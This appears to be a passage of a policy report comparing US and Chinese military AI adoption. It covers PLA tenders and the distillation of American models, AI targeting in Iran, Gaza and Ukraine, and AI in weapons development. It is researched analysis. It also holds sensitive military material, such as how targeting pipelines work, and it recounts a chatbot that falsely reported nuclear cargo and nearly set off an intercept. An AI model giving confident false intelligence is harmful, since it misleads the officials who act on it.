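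The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. US government testers rated Zhipu's newest model the best open-weight model yet at hacking. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated.

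The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu shows the PLA its models before releasing them, comparisons of public models understate what the PLA can use. The visits matter much less if the visitors only wanted advice on running a model anyone can download. The chairmen of both committees are Republicans who want to keep Chinese models out of federal work, and the report supports their case. However, the tenders are consistent with what CSET and Reuters found separately.

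### American chips and American models

A PLA laboratory requested 16 American H100 chips to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Export controls have almost no chance of keeping 16 chips from a laboratory when Chinese companies rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad. The 16 chips would have enough memory for about nine copies of the model, which was almost certainly the one DeepSeek made by retraining Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

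McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI chips between 2023 and 2026. Some units therefore want these chips, even though Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. Many other tenders require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses. Their better argument for export controls is that commercial laboratories, not the government, seem to train China's best models, so controls that slow those laboratories also slow the PLA.

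American models also help the PLA more directly. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's leading research academy, had used Meta's Llama to build a tool for possible military use (carried by Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged it very likely that the PLA used models from Meta and OpenAI, alongside Chinese ones, for intelligence work.

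Baptista reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July 2026 and found that military researchers widely used distillation. According to the longer version of the story on MyJoyOnline, one PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wanted AI to help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for secret material. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model entirely inside military networks. Other researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

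The two American models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were far from the best available when the unit published its paper in 2025. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. The researchers wanted cheap help with a narrow task, so a gap of a few months between the leading American and Chinese models would hardly have mattered to them.

The total of 80 is also not a count of systems copied from American ones. In one case, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-recognition model so that drones could keep analysing video after losing contact with their operators. Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, thinks the researchers want the American models' reasoning as well as their answers. Trevor Koverko, who runs an AI data company, told Reuters that distilled models acquire selected skills but remain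 weaker than the originals. Chinese military researchers also worry about their own models being copied. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model by studying its answers.

### From a purchase to a working system

A tender proves that a unit wanted something and was willing to disclose it, and an award proves that the unit chose a supplier. Neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the system worked or that anyone used it. Probasco and colleagues make the same point about their own data. They also leave out references to individual tenders, which are sensitive and no longer online, so readers have to ask them for any they want to check.

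Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Cheung and Lau quote experts at a PLA artillery academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. DeepSeek's V3 model suits them better but reasons less well and sometimes gives unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Some Chinese tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. A 2024 CSET study found that Chinese experts worried about the PLA's data collection and management, sensor quality and testing standards.

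Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from six countries and territories who had dealt with the PLA, the organisation that would have to use the AI. *Peace Disease*, their study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that the PLA will have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means finding and hitting targets that were not in the plan. AI should help most there, because the work consists of combining new information quickly.

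Each PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar. If AI software proposes a target in a minute but the two officers then argue about it for an hour, the software saves little time. Jones and colleagues also describe purges of senior officers and corruption that may extend to falsified training certificates and maintenance records. If maintenance records are false, an AI system that uses them to plan operations could count broken equipment as ready for use.

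Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, to balance a literature that mostly describes Chinese strengths. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), belongs to that literature. It calls China's recent build-up "historic", according to Noury's *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). It also says that China's progress on language models in 2024 "narrowed the performance gap" with the United States, according to DefenseScoop (2025). That judgement was a year old when the report appeared in December 2025. The Pentagon's assessment is compatible with that of Jones and colleagues, because China's military can have better models and still have a divided command.

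### Beijing's stated aims

China officially opposes anyone dominating AI. In a 2021 paper on military AI, its government urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". When American officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, China replied that the United States was pursuing AI "hegemonism". The US Department of War put the word "Dominance" in the heading of its strategy.

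China is behind, so it has good reason to oppose dominance and gives up little by doing so. The PLA's tenders show it trying to cancel American advantages as fast as it can. China also wants influence through its open-weight models. The House committees quote researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means making foreign users dependent on Chinese technology.

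Whether Beijing is racing to build AGI is a separate dispute. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build it, but government policy emphasises using AI. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. McFaul and Bresnick note that Beijing has also told Chinese laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips. Beijing would be unlikely to discourage its best companies from using the best chips if building AGI first were its overriding priority.

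The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which may mean it has begun to see them as strategic assets. Yet even the committees' chairmen, who view China very negatively, write that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing uses stolen technology to catch up. That description fits a country trying to stay close behind the leader better than one racing to build AGI itself, though Beijing could still start racing later.

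### The American strategy and contracts

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy is mainly about speed. In it, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to make new models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release, and to treat this as a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what its makers intend. The strategy also set up seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for planning and managing battles, and using AI to turn intelligence into new weapons more quickly.

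In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts allow more spending than all the PLA awards with known values in 2023 and 2024. The comparison is poor, partly because $200 million is the most the Pentagon may spend under each contract rather than what it has spent. Another reason is that the PLA gets open-weight models free and pays only for chips and for the contractors who adapt the models.

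The Pentagon's dependence on a company's cooperation became a problem in its dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy required new contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI within 180 days. That conflicted with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. The government argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance can do.

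The ban was much less strict in practice than on paper. The Air Force suspended its removal order within a month, and the NSA went on using Mythos. Removal may have been harder than expected, or officials may have disagreed about the policy. The February announcement was therefore a poor guide to American practice, and Chinese tenders are easy to misread in the same way.

About seven months after the ban, Emil Michael estimated that 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. If he is right, replacing one company took the Pentagon about as long as the American lead over China. Several companies' models could evidently do the work that moved, but the NSA kept the model that was hardest to replace.

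A dispute like this is unlikely in China. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and no company can withdraw an open-weight model that the PLA has already copied onto its own computers. A PLA unit that lists four families of models in one project can drop any of them. But foreign armies can also download the same models. The United States gets more exclusive models but has to negotiate for them.

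If an export order took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, as reported, the interruption was at most short or partial. Visitors to Arena were comparing Anthropic's Fable 5 with Kimi K3 in July, and Anthropic released two more versions of Fable later that year.

### Approval times and computing power

Before American forces can use software on a military network, an official has to sign an "authority to operate", which confirms that its security risks are acceptable. Approval commonly takes from a few months to more than a year, and another office may insist on repeating the work for its own network. Hegseth ordered offices to accept one another's approvals and gave a new body the power to waive rules that are not set by law.

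Approval times matter because the American lead in models is short. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight models are six months behind. If the Pentagon approves a model 30 days after its release, American forces have something the PLA cannot download for another five months. If approval takes a year, American forces are using a model that Chinese ones overtook six months earlier, and the PLA can download a better one even though American laboratories still lead.

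Computing power is another bottleneck. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but a classified network is physically separate from the internet and can use only the chips in its own approved data centres. Moving commercial chips there requires a secure building, cleared staff and enough electricity. Demand also rises quickly when people switch from asking single questions to using agents. If an agent uses 50 times as much computing power as a chat, a system that can serve 100,000 people chatting can serve only 2,000 using agents. The department promised in its strategy to spend heavily on more computing power, from data centres to equipment in the field.

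The PLA has the same difficulty, with fewer chips. When it requires four families of models to run on a network without internet access, that network needs enough hardware to run them. In July 2024, one unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer instead, and required that the supplier be able to provide Nvidia chips. It wanted 10 million core hours, the output of about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which is enough for a research project but far too little to supply an army.

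### Whether the fastest adopter wins

Hegseth's strategy is based on the belief that the side that adopts AI fastest will win, and adoption theory gives that belief some support. But Andrew Lohn of CSET argued in September 2026 that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless a country has a "theory of victory", an account of how its AI would lead to a result it wants. The same objection applies to winning a race to adopt AI.

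The advantage of a better model seems to depend on the job. Translation, medical records and image comparison only require a model that is good enough. Once both militaries have one, the military that gives it to more people gains more, and the better model's extra ability is largely wasted. Most PLA tenders that name a model are for such jobs, so China can benefit from AI without matching US models.

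Hacking, jamming and deception are different because the opponent uses AI too. If the defender's model is better, it may find and fix the weaknesses that the attacker's model would have found, and the attacker gains nothing by giving the weaker model to more people. The NSA's refusal to give up Mythos suggests that American officials see a real difference in model quality in these areas.

These records support only a rough estimate of which military adopts new models faster. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March a PLA unit was asking for a cyber range that included DeepSeek. If the project succeeded, and if choosing a supplier took two months and delivery three to six, the unit would have had a working prototype seven to ten months after the model's release. The American target of 30 days is much shorter, but it covers only access to a model, while the PLA unit was buying a system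 built around one.

This example assumes a PLA fielding delay of nine months and an American lead of six months. By the formula given earlier, American forces would have a new capability to themselves for 14 months if they fielded it in one month, and for three months if they took a year. Both sides would field it at the same time if the Americans took 15 months, and the PLA would have it three months earlier if the Americans took 18. Nobody outside the PLA knows whether nine months is right, or how many of its prototypes reach ordinary units. Repeat orders from the same unit would be better evidence than first orders, because few commanders reorder equipment that does not work.

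## Recent wars: what AI-assisted targeting has shown

Armed forces have used AI to choose or hit targets in at least four recent conflicts. These wars can show whether the software helps in combat, which contract notices can't, but most of the numbers come from the forces themselves or from companies that sell it.

| Where | System and the step it sped up | Claimed result | Who claimed it | What outsiders have confirmed |
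|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army exercises, to 2024 | Maven: finding targets and assigning weapons | About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | The corps that used it | Researchers watched one exercise but published no timings |
| Iran, 2026 | Maven with language models: the same steps | More than 1,000 targets in the first day | The US military | A very large bombing campaign, but not AI's share in it |
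| Venezuela, 2026 | Claude: step unknown | None published | Nobody | Nothing beyond press reports of its use |
| Ukraine | Software on small drones: the last stretch of flight | Hit rate rises from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent | A think-tank study | Real use in combat, but not the exact rates |
| Gaza, since 2021 | Gospel and Lavender: proposing buildings and people | 100 targets a day instead of 50 a year | A former Israeli chief of staff | That both systems exist, but not how fast they are |

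### Maven in exercises

The best early measurement of Maven is in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. Using Maven, about 20 people in the corps could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

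This is a hundredfold reduction in people, but if the two cells performed equally well, Maven may have saved no time. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and Probasco left out performance details because the system was in operational use. The Army wanted its firing units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

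The corps has continued to use Maven in its exercises. In a recent one, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport plane while receiving target data through the system, according to the U.S. Department of War. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits such tools with cutting the time between identifying a target and striking it from days to minutes. Neither source is neutral about the Army.

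Much of the gain seems to come from putting data in one place. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into Maven by 2024. Image-recognition software marks possible targets on a map. The user picks one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Officers used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

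### Iran and Venezuela

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot. Palantir's technology chief called the war the first large operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Yet the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

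CSIS attributes the first day's 1,000 targets to the United States alone and describes them as ten times what was possible before Maven. That comparison is shaky because Small Wars Journal attributes the same 1,000 to American and Israeli forces together. Israel announced that it had hit 500 targets that day, so if the total was joint, the American share was about half. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, estimated that the two militaries together hit at least 1,000 targets a day in the first days, but it relied on their own statements, so this isn't an independent count.

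The first day is also a poor measure of how fast anyone can find targets. Central Command already had a database of thousands of potential targets, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Planners could prepare strikes on them before the war and launch them together.

The later figures are more informative. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* quotes Cooper as saying that US forces hit nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours. If they hit 1,000 of those on the first day, the pace fell to about 320 a day over the next three days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the pace at that point at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day.

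Much less is known about the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir software. Nobody has published what Claude did, how much time it saved or whether the raid would have gone differently without it.

### Why ten times the targets is not ten times the strikes

Suppose an air force has enough aircraft and munitions for 300 strikes a day, but its analysts can propose only 100 targets a day, so it makes 100 strikes. If new software raises the number of proposals to 1,000, the air force can make 300 strikes. A tenfold increase in proposals has tripled the number of strikes, and raising proposals to 10,000 would not increase it further.

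With 1,000 proposals, commanders can pick the best 300. They can also move some analysts to other work. But to make more strikes, they need more aircraft, crews or bombs. Small Wars Journal lists aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop targets as reasons for the slower pace in Iran. Maven is meant to speed up target development, but it had evidently not removed that limit altogether.

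Stocks of munitions limit the total number of strikes as well as the daily rate. In the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, US forces used about 1.5 munitions per target. At that rate, a stock of 4,500 is enough for 3,000 targets, and lasts 30 days at 100 strikes a day or ten days at 300. Hitting the targets sooner may help a lot if it stops the enemy from firing back, but the stock also runs out sooner. FPRI (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, counted 5,197 munitions in the first 96 hours in Iran and concluded that the ability to reload was the real limit. Its count is much higher than Cooper's "more than 2,000", presumably because it covers more kinds of munition or more countries. US forces eased the problem by switching to cheaper short-range bombs, which was possible because Iran's air defences were already badly damaged.

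Analysts also have to check what each strike did. Suppose a fifth of the 300 strikes fail and analysts can check only half of the 300. Each day, about 30 targets survive without anyone knowing. The air force can bomb all 150 unchecked targets again, wasting most of those bombs, or risk leaving about 30 intact. AI can help by comparing images taken before and after a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven could process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. However, an image of a damaged roof doesn't prove that the command post under it has stopped working.

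Human review is the limit that commanders can most easily remove, because they can simply do less of it. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. Working 24 hours without sleep, one person could have spent 86 seconds on each of the first day's 1,000 targets, while ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each. Most checking should happen before a war starts, so these times are only illustrative, but the software makes a shortage of reviewers much more serious.

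The United States also ran short of targets worth hitting in Iran. By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor, who cites Axios.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has helped with a different bottleneck, radio jamming. Small attack drones are plentiful, but jamming often cuts the link to the pilot just before impact. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that follows a target through the camera after the pilot selects it, so the drone can fly the last few hundred metres by itself. A person still chooses the target in most cases, so calling these drones "autonomous" overstates what they do.

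*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study (Bondar, 2025), estimates that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hits would take about 130 drones instead of 670. An army with a fixed supply of drones would get five times as many hits, and would gain much more from this than from adding targets to a list that is already too long.

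The true gain may be smaller. Watling and Reynolds (2025) of RUSI, a British defence institute, found that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian pilot-guided drones hit their targets. If the hit rate without AI guidance is 30 per cent, adding it multiplies hits by two and a half. Smoke, trees and decoys can also cause errors in camera guidance. Both armies already avoid radio jamming without AI, by flying drones controlled through a long optical fibre.

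Ukraine also sped up its artillery with fairly simple software. The Times reported in 2022 that GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that matches each target with a suitable gun nearby, had cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to one. That figure comes from the program's supporters, and faster matching only helps if the guns have shells. The task is mostly a matching problem, like sending the nearest taxi, and Ukraine solved it before ChatGPT existed.

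### Target generation in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day when Israel used it in 2021.

The pace of bombing did not rise nearly as much. Figures that the Israeli magazine +972 collected in 2023, mostly from the Israeli military, allow a comparison of five campaigns.

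| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck targets more slowly in the 2021 campaign, which its officers called the first AI war, than in the 2012 one. The pace jumped in 2023, when Israel had much wider aims and looser rules about what it could bomb. Gospel probably helped sustain that pace, since a military that hits 429 targets a day soon uses up the list it made in peacetime. But nothing in the table suggests that software alone caused the increase.

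Lavender, a second Israeli system, rated people instead of buildings. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 in April 2024 that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly of low rank. One of his six sources, all unnamed intelligence officers, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

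The officers said that an internal check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have had no real link to an armed group. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without the records. The number of civilians killed in such strikes also depended on a decision by commanders, who, according to the officers, allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

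### Errors and the part AI played in them

In the worst known American error of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards base, and US databases still listed it as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon review. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

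In March, officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) said the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. By September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg were listing overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and old imagery. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

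These accounts are largely consistent. The record was wrong years before anyone entered it into Maven, so the target did not originate with the software. Maven recommended the site for the first day, and work on the target list that used to take hours took minutes. That left less time for someone to notice that the school had its own website. None of the remaining civilian-harm staff reviewed the target.

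The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN story that conflicts with other reporting. According to CNN, the targeting platform did warn that the intelligence was out of date, and officers ignored the warnings for "expediency". If CNN is right, the officers were more at fault than the software. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November.

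In another case, the AI itself made the mistake. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, which wrongly reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying evidence and stopped the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, but a false report about China is more dangerous than a delayed one.

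Faster targeting might protect civilians if analysts used the time saved to check more carefully, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence of this benefit in Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Its headline links Maven's arrival with more civilian harm. That link is hard to interpret because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

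Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, though the software could not determine who was inside. The commander ordered an attack on the vehicle. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

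### Leading models or older software

Most of the documented gains in speed came from software far simpler than the best commercial models. Maven began with image-recognition software trained to identify particular objects. Guidance software for a small drone has to run on a cheap chip. Lavender, as the officers described it, compared people's data with that of known militants, a standard use of machine learning.

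Iran is the main exception. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, but reports differ on what it did there. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, writes that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The first account may describe Maven as a whole. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok, xAI's large language model, had also supported the strikes.

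An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, claimed that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Strike rates in Iran can't confirm or refute the claim, because limits on aircraft and munitions would have hidden most of the gain. Showing how much model quality matters would require a test of the same staff doing the same work with a better and a worse model, and nobody has published one.

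Israel has also used commercial models. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that its military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI services after October 2023, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. A model a few months behind the best could do most of this work. The weaker side in a war can also rent good models. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped a user linked to Iran who was using Claude to gather targeting information on US naval forces.

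A better model might be more useful for catching mistakes than for adding speed. To notice that a supposed military site has a website, a playground and its own entrance, a system must combine several kinds of evidence. Leading models do this better than software that only recognises vehicles. But in the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and got the answer wrong.

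### How a war over Taiwan would differ

None of these wars was between equals with comparable AI. Hamas had no air force, and US and Israeli aircraft soon weakened Iran's air defences enough to bomb from close range. Ukraine and Russia are more evenly matched, but neither is a leader in AI. In a war over Taiwan, American aircraft would probably have to rely on scarce long-range missiles, so munitions would limit the number of strikes sooner than they did in Iran.

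Speed could nevertheless matter more there, because slow targeting would miss the moving ships of an invasion fleet. A building's location is still accurate after 12 hours, but a ship moving at 20 knots covers about 460 kilometres in the 743 minutes that the Army needed to pass on a target in 2020. In one minute, the ship covers about 600 metres.

China would also try to keep Maven from working. Iran could do little about the satellites, aircraft and data links that supply Maven with data, but the PLA plans to attack such systems at the start of a war. China would also have decoys and jammers, and its own AI to find American ships and bases. The exercises and wars so far have mostly shown how fast Maven is when its data keeps arriving, which might not happen in a war over Taiwan.

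## Tests and case reports: AI in weapons research and cyber operations

Targeting software helps armed forces use the weapons they already have. AI might also reduce the years it takes to develop new ones, and in hacking a model can carry out much of the attack itself. The evidence on weapons development is thin, and much of it comes from press releases about prototypes. The evidence on hacking is much better, and it includes the strongest evidence so far that models that are not for sale have military value.

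### Nuclear weapons laboratories

Three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three laboratories share. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and had since released its successor, GPT-5. The weapons scientists therefore got o3 about four months after ChatGPT subscribers, which is quick for a classified network.

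Officials mostly describe using AI for supporting work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, listed analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running its facilities. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* mentions research into how plutonium ages. One official told a Senate committee in writing that AI was helping to maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile, according to The Washington Times (2025). These statements are good evidence that the laboratories use AI, but none includes an estimate of the time saved. The laboratories have also spent a year on Chandler, a shared model that learns from data at all three without the data leaving the site where it is held. It was still a prototype in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*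 (2025).

Aires Tide is the only project with published timings. It is an 11-foot cone carrying instruments that record the heat and vibration a warhead would meet on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, nearly five times as fast as the usual two years or so. NNSA (2026) claims "seven times faster" and 15 times cheaper, but its comparison is with traditional manufacturing, so its figure may cover only part of the work.

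AI planned the internal layout and helped the vehicle withstand heat and stress, and a 3D printer made the shell in less than six days, but nobody has published how much of the saving came from each. In May 2026 the team dropped a half-size version from a balloon at 32,000 feet. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly seven kilometres a second. The laboratories have shown that they can build the vehicle quickly, but not yet that it survives the conditions it is meant to measure. Sandia calls it a concept demonstrator and does not intend to produce it.

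### Aircraft, ships and drones

Engineers can also use AI in place of slow simulations. A physics simulation of how air flows around a wing can take hours, while a model trained on earlier simulations can give a rough answer in seconds. Engineers can then compare thousands of shapes with the model and run the full simulation on the best few.

It is much less clear that the finished aircraft arrives sooner. Boeing and Saab designed the T-7A, a training jet for the US Air Force, with unusually detailed digital models. They first flew it in December 2016, after about three years of work. The Air Force planned to have it ready for use in 2024 but later moved the date to 2027, partly because of trouble with the ejection seats. Even if AI had reduced the three years of design to nothing, the Air Force would still have needed more than a decade to choose a winner, test the aircraft, correct faults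 and start production. Today's AI, which the T-7A's designers did not have, would not have removed most of those later steps.

Chinese publications also tend to report a large gain on one task. In 2023 engineers at the China Ship Design and Research Centre reported that an AI had laid out a warship's electrical system in a day, a job they said normally takes nearly a year. In 2025 Wang Yongqing, a chief designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek, partly to spare researchers tedious screening work. Building a warship still takes years, and neither report described a weapon that entered service early.

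Small drones should benefit sooner, because manufacturers can change their software in days and don't have to prove they are safe for a pilot. Ukrainian officials say the country made about 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. But this increase came mainly from opening more workshops and buying commercial parts, many of them Chinese. AI has improved the guidance of some of these drones, but their motors, batteries and explosives still have to be manufactured.

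### How much of a weapons programme AI can speed up

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is much more optimistic about the savings. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because desk workers' pay makes up so much of the cost. His most concrete evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

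| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | Cognitive work, in Pimpale's view |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48 per cent | Most of it |
| Finance, legal work, contracts and other administration | 21–22 per cent | Almost all of it |
| Making and launching what they sell | 31–51 per cent | A mixture |

The first two rows add up to about half of spending at one company and 70 per cent at the other. Pimpale's claim is easy to test with Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If *s* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *k* is how many times faster it gets, then

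speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If *s* = 0.6, which lies between the two companies' values, and *k* = 10, the accelerated work shrinks from 60 per cent of the original time to 6 per cent, and the other 40 per cent is unchanged. The total is 46 per cent of the original time, so the programme runs about 2.2 times faster and takes 4.6 years instead of ten. If AI did its share instantly, the programme would still take four years, a speed-up of only 2.5 times.

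| Share of a ten-year programme that AI speeds up | Duration if AI is ten times as fast | Duration if AI needs no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 60 per cent | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 70 per cent | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.9 years | 1 year |

The same arithmetic applies to money. If all the research and administration at the company with the 70 per cent share became free, its costs would fall by a factor of 3.3. A tenfold saving would require a share of at least 90 per cent. Pimpale brings the share closer to that by arguing that manufacturing also involves a lot of engineering, and that the price of a component mostly reflects its supplier's cognitive work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, while its physical parts may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point, but the saving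 reaches the military only if suppliers also automate and then lower their prices, and a supplier with no competitors has little reason to lower them.

Rocket Lab and Firefly are also atypical because they are young companies developing larger rockets, so they spend heavily on research. A firm that has made the same missile for 20 years will spend a much larger share of its money on manufacturing. An activity's share of spending can also differ from its share of time, because a missile waiting for its turn on a test range costs little but still delays the programme.

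Some tests take a long time no matter how skilled the designer is. To be 90 per cent confident that a missile works at least 95 per cent of the time, a military needs 45 successful flights without a failure, because a missile that worked exactly 95 per cent of the time would pass all 45 about one time in ten. At one flight a week, that takes most of a year. Better simulations could reduce the number of flights, but only once the officials who certify the missile trust the simulations.

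Aires Tide did better than the table might suggest. Cutting 24 months to five requires speeding up at least 79 per cent of the work, even if the accelerated part then takes no time at all. This was possible because the printer also sped up manufacturing, and because a demonstrator, unlike a nuclear warhead or a crewed aircraft, needs no production line and little certification.

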